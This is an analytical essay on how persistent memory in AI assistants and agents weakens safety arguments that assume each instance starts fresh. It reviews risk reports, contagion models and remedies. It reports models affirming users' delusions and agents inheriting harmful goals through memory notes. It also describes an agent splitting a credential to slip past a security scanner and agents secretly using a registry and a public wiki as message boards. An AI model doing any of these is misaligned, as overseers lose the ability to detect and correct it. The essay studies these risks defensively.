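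On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 did this 1.1% of the time with the chat history and 2.6% to 3.7% with the memory systems. On moral dilemmas, the rate rose from 5.7% to between 18.1% and 41.2%. Following a user's stated values is less clearly a mistake on a moral question, although the researchers used dilemmas on which most people agreed. The smaller increase on science and medicine is better evidence that memory made the answers worse.

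Much of the problem arose because the software tended to save the user's claim but not the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when it had challenged it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction in the conversation. AWS's default prompt for facts also extracts information only from the user's messages, so it could lose corrections in the same way.

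*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory, but only 56% to 63% with a memory of the user's mistaken beliefs or irrelevant preferences. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%.

Retrieving the right information didn't always help. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 gave it only a user's updated preference, but only 26% of the time when Mem0 also supplied the old one. An assistant that had stored both deadlines for the grant report could make the same kind of mistake.

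### Delusional conversations

Some people have developed or deepened false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Jain and colleagues cite two cases from press reports. In one, a ChatGPT user became convinced over 300 hours of conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. In the other, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough.

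Such reports can't show that memory was the cause, even when the person had it turned on. The person's mental health, the model's tendency to agree and the length of the conversation could all have contributed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that researchers haven't yet established that chatbot use itself causes psychosis.

A controlled experiment shows that earlier messages affect a model's replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm and had newer models write the next reply. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to conversations where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages also raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about four percentage points, after the researchers allowed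 for similar behaviour in the chatbot's earlier replies.

The added messages came from the same conversation, so this tested a long context window, not memory between chats. Persistent memory could carry some of that material into a new chat, though usually much less text, which might weaken the effect. But a profile that recorded "User has discovered a new formula" would also omit any doubts the user or the assistant had expressed.

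The choice of model can also make a large difference. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a user's delusion to any degree in fewer than 5% of their replies, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. If a person changes models and turns on memory in the same month, it is therefore hard to tell how much either change affected the replies.

### When memory makes answers better

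The same influence can also correct a model's mistakes. When Bensal and colleagues stored a user's correct belief, the memory systems corrected about 38% to 43% of the model's wrong answers on science, and the full chat history corrected 40%. On moral questions, Mem0 and MemOS corrected about 87%, but models made few mistakes on these without memory, so the figure probably comes from a small number of questions.

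Giving a model well-chosen parts of past conversations can also work better than giving it everything. Xiang and colleagues report that when a user's preference conflicted with the evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 60% of questions correctly with the full conversation and 84% with a simple search of past conversations. Other memory systems did far worse on the same task, and one scored below 1%.

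Memory also preserves useful limits, such as a user's vegetarian diet or a rule against touching the production database. The higher merge rate for GitHub's coding agent suggests that such knowledge helps in real work. An assistant that ignored its memory would avoid some flattery but also lose these limits.

Instructions to be cautious involve the same trade-off. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full conversation, its score improved by 31.6% when evidence and memory conflicted, but across the systems tested, it became 13% to 21% worse at using valid preferences. Asking it "Are you sure?" generally made its answers worse.

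Changing what the software saves worked better. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's short extracts with summaries that kept both the user's and the assistant's contributions. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, while accuracy on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. Their version could not update old summaries, so it might do worse after months of use.

### What a sound test needs

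A sound test would give the same model the same tasks with an empty memory, a realistic memory from a few weeks of use, and one built up over many months. The product's own software should write those memories, because errors often begin at that step. The tests shouldn't add anything to memory, and each task would need several runs.

The comparison also needs a control for length. For a request such as "Was I wrong to leave my friend's wedding early?", researchers could replace the user's memory with a stranger's memory of the same size. If the model became more flattering with either memory, the likely cause would be the extra text or the instruction to personalise. If only the user's own memory had this effect, the personal details would matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a similar design with invented users, including both profiles that match the person asking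 and profiles that don't.

Researchers should score useful behaviour in the same test, including whether the model follows valid preferences and remembers safety rules. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by never using its memory. People should also check a sample of the automated scores at each stage to see whether they become less accurate as memory grows.

Outside researchers can run much of this on open systems, but they can't easily load two years of memory into ChatGPT or Claude and keep it unchanged during the test, as OpenAI and Anthropic can. The companies would need to repeat the test after a redesign, since ChatGPT's new summary and Claude's new topic files may contain different details from the same conversations than the earlier versions did.

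## Which safety arguments assume that every instance starts fresh?

Testing a model with an empty memory makes sense if the instances people use also start with one. Several other safety arguments depend on the same condition, though developers don't always state it. These arguments concern what happens when a session goes wrong, how far a harmful plan can get, how instances affect each other, and how much a reviewer has to read.

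### Five premises

Suppose the clothing shop's refund agent had no memory at all. The shop could then rely on five premises:

1. Tests on fresh instances describe the deployed ones. If the agent handles 1,000 test requests without an improper refund, its true failure rate on requests like those is probably below 0.3%, because at any higher rate a clean run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. In a stateless system, this estimate is as good for the agent's three-hundredth day as for its first.
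2. Ending a session clears any bad state. A customer may confuse the agent, or a web page may contain hostile instructions, but the next instance receives neither. Staff can deal with a session that has gone wrong by closing it, although this won't recover a refund the agent has already paid.
3. A plan can't outlast its session. An agent that started working towards something harmful would have to finish before the session ended. Otherwise, a later instance would have to arrive at the same plan from its own inputs.
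4. Instances influence each other only through channels the developer chose. If the agents can write only to the order database, the shop can look for any influence between them there.
5. Each transcript can be judged on its own. Together with the fixed instructions, it contains everything the instance had to go on. A reviewer can decide whether a refund was reasonable without reading older sessions, and can estimate the rate of misconduct from a random sample.

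All five follow from a memory m that never changes, but they don't make a model safe. Every instance has the same weights, so a flaw from training can appear in thousands of sessions even if those sessions never communicate. Statelessness helps more with problems that begin in a particular session. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "context-dependent misalignment", in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of interactions. Anthropic contrasts it with coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue across many kinds of work.

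### Drexler's bounded services

The idea of dividing AI work into separate, limited jobs is older than today's chatbots. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Even the development of new AI systems could be divided this way. Much of the earlier writing had pictured a very capable AI as a single agent with long-range goals of its own.

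A translation service shows why this might be safer. Its job ends when it returns the text, and translating well doesn't require it to influence what happens next month. People or other software decide how to use the translation.

Drexler's argument depends more on bounded tasks than on an empty memory. A translation service could keep a glossary of a client's preferred terms and still do one limited job at a time. But the two ideas are easy to confuse because a stateless session fits his description so well. Many AI control protocols, procedures for using a model safely even if it is misaligned, rely on separate instances that people can reset.

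### Anthropic's 2025 pilot report

Developers use some of these premises in their own risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is the company's first attempt at a full risk assessment and focuses on Claude Opus 4. It concludes that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

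In a passage headed "Post-Deployment Continuity", Anthropic (2025) argues that if its tests had missed something important, its models would very likely have behaved in surprising ways after release. Anthropic takes "some assurance" from the fact that earlier models of similar ability had shown no clear change between testing and real use. The passage doesn't mention memory. It uses experience with past models to support the premise that test results apply to deployed instances, which is better than simply assuming it.

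That experience comes from a period when Claude remembered very little. Anthropic set 20 August 2025 as the cutoff for evidence, three weeks before the first customers got Claude's automatic memory. The good record of earlier models is therefore weak evidence about models with months of stored memory.

The same passage describes a case in which early tests made the model look better than it was. Anthropic first found that Opus 4 tended to dispute simulated users' delusions with some sympathy. A larger investigation after release showed that it became less reliable as conversations went on and users kept insisting. Anthropic changed the system prompt and the training of newer models. The problem arose within long conversations, not through persistent memory, and Anthropic considered it irrelevant to sabotage, which seems fair. Still, the model's behaviour at the start of a conversation did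 not predict its later behaviour well.

Elsewhere in the pilot report, Anthropic comes close to assuming that a plan can't outlast its session. It argues that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are "stable across interactions", because when the model acted badly in tests, its aims came largely from the scenario it was in. Anthropic therefore didn't expect sabotage that required subtle actions "coordinated across many unconnected contexts". That prediction doesn't cover contexts connected by memory.

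Neither argument is enough to support the conclusion by itself. Anthropic relied on Opus 4's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. It warned that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk.

### The 2026 argument about spread

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contains a more direct argument about separate instances in the section "Constraints on the propagation of complex plans and of context-dependent misalignment". The *Sabotage Risk Report* contains almost the same text.

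Anthropic imagines a Claude Code session in which the model comes across information that makes it misaligned. The session would be very unlikely to have the access to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. It could try to spread its aims to other sessions by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post on social media. But those channels carry plain text, which employees or automatic monitors check.

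Anthropic expects that somebody would probably notice if a large piece of such information reached hundreds of instances within a few days. Most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, so people would probably have time to stop the spread. The first attempt might also fail, or make other instances behave so erratically that people noticed.

The more instances a problem affects, the more likely monitoring is to sample at least one of them. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered at least 10% of prompts from most internal Claude Code users. As a rough calculation, if each of 100 affected sessions had an independent 10% chance of being sampled, the chance of missing them all would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The monitor would still have to recognise the problem in what it sampled. The argument explicitly concerns a large piece of information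 spreading widely, so it is less reassuring about a short note that reaches a few sessions.

Anthropic doesn't name memory among the channels in this section, though its list ends with "etc." The closest example it gives is compaction, which might carry information through a single session that outgrows its context window.

Anthropic does mention memory in a different section, on Opus 4.6's ability to reason without showing its reasoning. It thinks the model is unlikely to be able to send complex plans to other instances in a hidden code, and that this limit "likely applies" to instances in the same user session, including sessions that use memory, compaction or subagents. Anthropic bases this on the model's results in tests of coded reasoning and acknowledges that it has no direct evidence about the model's ordinary output. The claim covers only hidden messages, not whether memory could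 carry a plan written in ordinary words or whether anyone would notice it there.

The clearest use of the premise about plans is also in that section, where Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is probably too weak at unseen reasoning to "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" without being detected. An instance needs to rederive a plan only if it hasn't received one from an earlier instance.

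The February argument depends on Anthropic's own safeguards. The company's automatic monitors didn't cover outside customers, for whom it had no sabotage monitoring beyond ordinary reports from users and researchers. The argument therefore doesn't support the same conclusion about a customer's shared memory store.

### What changed in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released to only a few customers. The update repeats the section on spread but states several of its claims more cautiously.

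Anthropic no longer says that one session would be very unlikely to have enough access to cause a catastrophe, or that most routes to catastrophe leave a few days to intervene. It now makes the narrower claim that early detection limits the risk when an attack takes days or people can repair the damage. It also accepts that models might find unmonitored channels or write text that monitors can't interpret, but considers the remaining risk low because Mythos Preview didn't seem to use coded reasoning in training.

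Anthropic also considers spread through outside channels, such as agents communicating on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. It rates this risk as low for Mythos Preview partly because few people had access to the model, which wouldn't be true of a model on general release. The channels it names still don't include memory.

A footnote elsewhere in the April report puts a number on the benefit of independent instances. Suppose a misaligned model has n good opportunities to attack and, for its own reasons, would want to attack exactly once. If it attacks with probability p each time, independently, then

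P(exactly one attack) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The best choice is p = 1/n. Even then, the chance of getting either no attacks or more than one is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which is about 56% for three opportunities and approaches 63% as n grows. The calculation applies only if what happens at one opportunity has no effect on the others, which is much easier to assume when instances share no information.

The section on spread seems to have had little influence on Anthropic's overall judgement, since Anthropic doesn't refer back to it in the later summaries of alignment and monitoring. In the alignment summary, Anthropic acknowledges that testing can't cover every situation, and says it tried to narrow that gap by including records of real work from an internal trial. It thought the remaining risk came from changes in internal use, such as heavy use of a new "scaffold" (the software around a model) that brought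 out behaviour nobody had seen before. A new memory system would fit that description, although Anthropic doesn't give it as an example.

### Redwood Research's objection

In May 2026, Redwood Research argued that companies couldn't keep treating the aims a model has at release as a reliable guide to its aims throughout its use. A harmful long-term goal might emerge in a rare situation, such as a particularly ambitious task with real resources. The instance with that goal would have a reason to pass it on, because more instances pursuing it would make success more likely.

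Redwood considers this the most plausible way for current models to become consistently and strategically misaligned, though still quite unlikely. It might also require less ability than deceiving the developer from the start, because a model that acquired a harmful goal after release would not have had to hide it during training and evaluation.

Redwood considers the objection that models are "in some sense stateless" because they see only their current input. It accepts the description but doubts that the objection is decisive. If other instances can alter that input, for instance through a shared codebase, a model's behaviour can change even though its weights don't.

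Redwood's real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood treats this as an unusual trait spreading during deployment. The episode shows that odd behaviour can become common after release, but it is much weaker evidence that a harmful goal could spread unnoticed, because Grok did this in public, where anyone could notice.

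Redwood also looked at what companies had published about their recent models:

| Company and model | Overall risk of losing control of the model | Spread of misalignment after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Assessed | Discussed, but not used in the overall assessment |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Assessed | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | No substantive analysis, though more evidence than Google or xAI, for example about monitoring | Not discussed |
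| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 | No substantive analysis; a separate paper mentions "goal drift" | Not discussed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No substantive analysis | Not discussed |

Redwood largely agrees with Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, including the view that the model wasn't good enough at careful, secret, long-term planning to spread misalignment without someone noticing fairly quickly. Redwood expects that limit to disappear soon. Anthropic would then need a different argument, and Redwood doubts two obvious alternatives.

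One argument is that earlier deployments showed no such spread, so the next one probably won't either. "Post-Deployment Continuity" uses the same reasoning, which gets weaker as models become more capable. The other argument is that a model which becomes misaligned by accident would probably do so at a bad moment and get caught. Redwood replies that a misaligned model might not try anything until it had a good opportunity, but concedes that a model whose aims concerned only its current task might take more risks, since it couldn't wait for a better chance.

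Redwood expects the danger to grow partly because developers will deliberately let models retain more from their work. It mentions access to more of a company's information, continual learning and "persistent vector memory", which would store information as numbers that people can't read directly. Redwood is therefore mostly forecasting the effects of richer memory than the readable text in current products, though it also lists altered memory files among the possible routes.

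The forecast can be made more precise with a simple model of contagion. Suppose each affected instance leaves a record that n later instances receive, and each of those adopts the behaviour with probability q. The average number of new cases from each old one is then

R = n × q

The behaviour spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. At the 7% rate at which Mythos Preview continued inherited sabotage in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a record would have to reach at least 15 instances for the behaviour to keep spreading. The rate for ordinary memory notes may be quite different, but by this formula richer memory could raise the risk even if models became no more inclined to misbehave, because each record could reach more instances.

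Redwood recommends that Anthropic treat spread from one instance to another as a separate route to harm and assess whether a model's motivations remain stable during use. It also suggests training models to have a more stable character and continuing to audit them after release.

### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and increased uncertainty, and thought its arguments would probably still have supported the lower rating. Neither reason concerns memory.

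The report describes misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". By this definition, a model can be aligned in one session and misaligned in the next without any change to its weights. Memory is part of the context, so the definition allows for its effects.

Anthropic separates pervasive misalignment, which should appear in training or testing, from context-dependent misalignment, which is narrow enough for tests to miss. It expects little harm from unknown severe cases of context-dependent misalignment, but it is less confident of this than it is in ruling out pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz finds the arguments for this rather weak and thinks they rest mostly on Anthropic's experience so far. They therefore still depend on the premise that past behaviour in use is a guide to future behaviour. If one instance could pass on to others whatever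 triggered its misalignment, a rare context could also become common.

The August report assesses the same eight routes to harm as the February report. Redwood had proposed in May that Anthropic add a separate route for spread between instances, but Anthropic had not done so.

Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it expects. He points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that Anthropic found this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Evaluation runs differ from the internal coding sessions that the argument about spread describes, but that argument depends heavily on somebody noticing a problem, and in this case nobody did for some time.

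In October 2026, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates risks from AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had rated it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* presents the review as questioning Anthropic's methods but accepting the rating.

METR agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

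Those conclusions affect the two main supports for Anthropic's argument about spread, though they aren't specifically about memory. METR's view of the models' abilities fits the claim that models can't yet plan well enough to spread misalignment unnoticed. Its doubts about monitoring make it less certain that anyone would catch the models once they can.

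## How far do today's memory features undermine that assumption?

Anthropic's risk reports barely discuss memory, so anyone relying on the five premises has to infer how memory affects them from how the products behave. The effect depends mostly on who can write to a memory and who later reads it. In the table, a premise "holds" if the design still guarantees it, "weakens" if it is true only within limits, and "fails" if a safety argument can't rely on it without another safeguard.

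| Premise | Bare model call | One person's chatbot memory | Repository memory shared by coding agents | Company store written by many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on fresh instances describe the deployed ones | Holds | Weakens: memory grows after the test | Weakens: agents can check some notes against the code | Fails: every store is different and keeps changing |
| Ending a session clears any bad state | Holds | Fails for anything saved or searchable | Fails until a note expires or an agent corrects it | Fails until someone corrects or replaces the store |
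| A plan can't outlast its session | Holds | Weakens: a note can carry a plan, but a chat offers few ways to act on it | Weakens: a note can carry a plan, but code review may stop it | Fails: a later session may have the permissions the plan needs |
| Instances influence each other only through chosen channels | Holds | Holds between accounts | Weakens: one developer's session can change a colleague's | Weakens: the developer chose the store but not what agents write in it |
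| A reviewer can judge each transcript on its own | Holds | Fails: the record may omit the memories that the software loaded | Weakens: the reviewer also needs the notes and the code | Weakens: the transcript shows what the agent read, but not where it came from |

A bare model call keeps all five premises as long as the developer's program saves nothing between calls. An agent with tools may break some of them even without a memory feature. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined public software for testing agents. With one tool's default settings, they could send data over a shared network between two test runs that were supposed to be separate. They supplied the address themselves, so they did not show that agents would find the route on their own.

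Closing a stateless session clears any bad information in it, even if nobody has noticed the problem. Once software saves something from a session, closing the session no longer clears it. Users can still delete a bad memory and agents can correct it, but only if they notice it.

The premise that plans don't carry over between sessions is hard to restore because memory features are partly meant to keep users' plans. A user who mentions on Monday that she is leaving her job in June wants the assistant to know that on Friday. If the model saved a plan of its own, that would be ordinary text too, so the software couldn't tell it from a user's plan by its format.

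Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a harmful plan could reach a well-behaved agent through another agent's memory. They used system prompts to give one agent an unwanted goal that it couldn't yet act on. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then received the first agent's memory. Across ten models, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt had stated it. The rate was 18% when the prompt had described only the first agent's values, and zero without either kind of prompt.

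These rates show that an agent without an unwanted goal can pick one up from notes. They don't measure how often this would happen by itself, because the researchers had searched for prompts that worked. In 53% of the successful runs with a stated goal, the second agent's visible output didn't reveal what it had done.

A sequence of actions can also be harmful even when no single action looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split a login credential in two to get it past a security scanner, then reassembled it. This happened within one long run. With memory, an agent could take such steps in different sessions, and a reviewer who read only one transcript might see nothing unusual.

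### How a rare problem becomes common

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a bad state, such as a harmful goal or a dangerous false belief, arises in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. If every session starts fresh, 0.01% of sessions are affected.

Now suppose the software stores the bad state, which survives each later session with probability 0.99. If bₜ is the share of memories in a bad state at session t, then

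bₜ₊₁ = 0.99bₜ + 0.0001(1 − bₜ)

The share stops changing when new cases balance the ones that clear:

b = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

That is about a hundred times the stateless rate, although the model is no more likely to go wrong in any given session, because each bad state lasts for 100 sessions on average instead of one. Starting from empty memories, the share is only about 0.1% after 10 sessions and 0.6% after 100, so a short trial would miss most of the increase.

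Changing the survival rate makes a large difference:

| Chance of surviving each session | Average number of sessions affected | Long-run share of sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh start) | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9% |

Nobody has measured the survival rate for ordinary use. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the agent that wrote the harmful note and the one that might act on it. In five of the eight tests where memory grew substantially, the note still worked about as well at the end. If that proportion were typical, the survival rate would be about 0.995 per session. But the researchers had chosen notes that worked, and the sessions in between could only add to memory, whereas an agent in Claude Code or Managed Agents could delete the note.

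The three notes that lost their effect were for the most harmful goals in that experiment. Memory can spread corrections as well as mistakes. In one case, an agent recognised the note as malicious and saved a warning, which later sessions read.

### What sharing adds

Suppose 100 agents share one store and each runs one session a day. At the same invented rate, a bad state enters the store on about 1% of days. If the only way to clear it is a daily check that succeeds 1% of the time, the store is in a bad state on

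0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50%

of days. With ten agents, the figure is 9%. Adding agents adds chances for something to go wrong, but the daily check catches no more than before.

Agents could do some of the checking themselves. If they work one after another and each session has a 1% chance of clearing the bad state, the long-run share stays at about 1%, however many agents there are. But that calculation assumes the checks are independent. Agents running the same model will tend to miss the same errors, so a hundredth agent may catch very little that the others missed. Whenever the store is bad, every agent that reads it is exposed.

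A bad state can also spread from one memory store to another. Persistence increases n in the earlier contagion formula, R = n × q, because a note that lasts ten times as long has about ten times as many chances to spread, even if agents communicate no more often. Wu and colleagues use a similar formula, which also gives the size of an outbreak. If R is below 1, each original case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, counting itself, which is about 1.7 cases when R is 0.4 and ten when R is 0.9.

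Estimates of q, the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour, vary widely. In Wu and colleagues' tests, four models took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. After they inherited another model's unfinished harmful task, the rates were 40% to 95%. The inherited record ended with the harmful action ready to carry out, and the only new instruction was to continue, so an ordinary memory note would probably have less effect. Wu and colleagues also didn't observe a recipient passing the behaviour on to another agent.

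Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found more resistance. They gave one of six coding agents an idea to spread by private message, then checked whether the others had written it into their memory files. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales and started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project". Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 didn't adopt the idea that AI should dominate humans, but three other models did. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The researchers describe the risk as real but currently limited.

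An average can also hide uneven spread. In the simulated population in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents caused most of the infections, and the largest spreaders infected others mainly through a single shared item. Finding and removing one file could therefore stop much of an outbreak, but a random sample of sessions might miss it.

### Size limits do little

Claude Code's 25-kilobyte limit on its memory index leaves enough room for a harmful plan. At about six characters per English word, including the space, 25KB holds roughly 4,000 words, and a goal and a detailed plan would fit in a few hundred. The line that led to the shop's wrong refunds, "Customers have 60 days to return clothing," is seven words long.

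The plan could also be in one of Claude's more detailed notes, with only a pointer to it in the index.

A size limit can still help by pushing old notes out. In one of Das and colleagues' tests, a harmful note lost its effect under 59KB of unrelated material, but two others remained almost fully effective under about 58KB. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that cutting memory short, summarising it and ranking notes for retrieval didn't reliably remove malicious instructions. Size limits exist mainly to save context-window space, and a short harmful note takes up little of it.

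### Objections

Readable memory is easier to inspect than a hidden state inside a model. It helps most when the reader also has the evidence needed to judge it. An employee can open `returns.md` and compare it with the shop's policy, but somebody has to do that, and a bad note may look normal without the policy beside it. Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 screen each note before the software saved it, using only the note's text. With screening, clearly harmful goals succeeded in 14% of runs, down from 48%, while goals that were undesirable in context still succeeded in 40%, down from 68%.

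A stronger objection is that agents could already pass information between sessions through code, tickets and email. They have also found less obvious routes. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents working on separate cybersecurity tests had turned an internal software registry into a message board. Wu and colleagues cite an outside investigation that counted about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had used a public site in the same way.

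OpenAI found that such behaviour had also appeared during training. Without needing a memory product, agents wrote notes into shared systems, often as external memory, and other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that they could use the same place to collaborate.

The assumption of a fresh start was therefore already unreliable for agents with tools. Memory still makes passing information much easier, because the software delivers the note and the next agent has reason to trust it. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tools but let files persist, the first agent still wrote its goal to a file in 74% of sessions. But the whole process succeeded in only 11% of runs, compared with 71% with memory, mainly because the second agent often didn't find and open the file. A chatbot with no tools had no way to pass information between sessions before memory was added.

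Users can also switch memory off, which protects a particular conversation and gives researchers a baseline for comparison. This does much less to support a safety argument about a product that most people use with memory on, because the argument has to cover the sessions people actually have. The 11% result means that switching off the memory feature doesn't isolate an agent that can leave files behind. A company that turned memory off everywhere would also lose the feature's benefits, such as developers accepting a higher share of Copilot's code changes.

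The last objection is that consumer memory doesn't cross accounts. If Maya's assistant saves a false belief or a harmful goal, memory doesn't carry it to Tom's assistant, which is a good reason to expect little spread among consumer chatbots. But it can still affect Maya's own later sessions, and the same model could make the same mistake separately in thousands of accounts.

Connected apps could also spread the false belief indirectly. Maya's assistant might put it in an email to Tom, whose assistant could then read the email and save the belief. Each step could fail, though, and Tom might notice the mistake first. In *AI memory explained*, Kumari quotes a security company's chief executive who worries that someone could manipulate an assistant into acting across everything it is connected to.

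### What the remedies restore

No single remedy restores the guarantee of a fresh start, but several restore part of it.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Limits on which instances can influence each other | Bad notes inside the scope |
| Expiry | Some clearing without anyone noticing a problem | Notes that agents keep renewing |
| Read-only access | A barrier that a misled agent can't write across | Bad notes from anyone who can still write |
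| Review before changes take effect | A chance to stop a bad state or plan before the next session | Errors that look plausible |
| Rollback | Clearing, once someone has found the problem | Later notes based on the bad one |
| Tests with realistic memory | Evidence about instances like the deployed ones | Anything saved after the test |
| Monitoring across sessions | The background a reviewer needs to judge a transcript | Problems the monitor doesn't recognise |

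The invented example roughly shows how much each safeguard helps. If only one of the 100 agents can write to the shared store, bad states enter it a hundredth as often, and the share of bad days falls from 50% to about 1%. For a single agent with its own memory, a reviewer who stops half of all bad notes cuts the long-run share from 1% to 0.5%. Deleting every note after 30 sessions, with no renewals, instead cuts it to about 0.26%. A limit like GitHub's does not guarantee that reduction, because it may restart whenever an agent uses the note.

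Another advantage of narrow scope and read-only access is that software can enforce them without judging whether a note is true. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to pass them on. The researchers had developed the messages in a group where every agent could message every other, so messages designed for the narrower arrangement might have spread the ideas further.

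Background synthesis is well suited to review. According to Anthropic, developers can watch a dreaming run as it happens, read its transcript afterwards, and inspect the new store before any agent uses it. Reviewing every note an agent saves while working would take much more time, so a company might review only what goes into a shared store.

Rollback is harder than restoring one old file. Suppose an agent reads the false 60-day limit and writes a new note telling colleagues to approve a 45-day return. Correcting `returns.md` leaves that note in place. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that poisoned content can be hard to clean up, and describes a test that tracks an original item and anything derived from it. Restoring the whole store to an earlier date would remove both notes, but also everything useful that agents had saved since.

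Anthropic's Managed Agents also lets developers archive a memory store, which makes it read-only and stops new sessions from using it. Archiving could contain a problem while someone investigates, but it is permanent, so developers would need a new store for their agents.

Tests with realistic memory address the first premise most directly. OpenAI did something similar for long runs within one session when it built tests from cases where an internal model had got around its restrictions. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in use. A company could test a copy of its memory store each month, but the result would apply only to the store as it was on that date, and a new note could change the agent's behaviour the next day.

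Monitoring could fill some of that gap. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved memories before the agent answers. If it predicts a problem, the software can remove the suspect memories, answer without any memory or ask for a further check. The monitor caught 97% of memory-induced failures on the medical stream and 98% on the registrar stream. Its reported scores imply that a little under half of its warnings on the medical stream and about 60% on the registrar stream were false alarms. Those figures rely on labels from the automated judge that had overcounted failures, so the true share of false alarms is probably higher.

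That monitor checks one answer at a time. To catch a plan that unfolds over several sessions, a monitor would have to connect the session that wrote a note with the ones that loaded it, and many current logs don't make that possible. OpenAI's newer monitor reviews a whole run and can pause it, but a run that loads another run's note may look like an ordinary new task.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default. Existing controls for personal chat memory come fairly close to that standard, though most people probably won't use them often. Company stores need more controls because any writer can affect many readers. Anthropic's platform provides most of the necessary tools, but it defaults to read-write access, and a shared store should be read-only by default.

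### Memory that people can't read

Several of these remedies depend on memory being text. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) says that an assistant that remembers its user is a system designed to read selected notes. That description fits all the main products. Some products use numbers to find notes with a similar meaning, but the model still receives the notes as text. In the "vector memory" that Redwood Research expects, the model would presumably use the numbers directly.

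Updating the model's weights would cause similar problems. Suppose the clothing shop retrained its agent every night on that day's sessions, and the false 60-day limit became part of the model. Staff could find the mistake only by testing how the agent handled returns. They could restore last week's weights, but the agent would lose everything else it had learned since then.

Tests on the released model would also cover a version the shop no longer used. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, says that people trust current models partly because their weights stay the same, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. However, the shop could test each updated version before letting it handle refunds, whereas a note in a shared memory store can take effect immediately.

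None of the main products stores an individual customer's memories in the model's weights. *Continual Learning in Token Space*, which summarizes an argument by the agent company Letta, names Cursor's code-completion model as a notable exception to the practice of keeping weights frozen, but that model learns from many users together.

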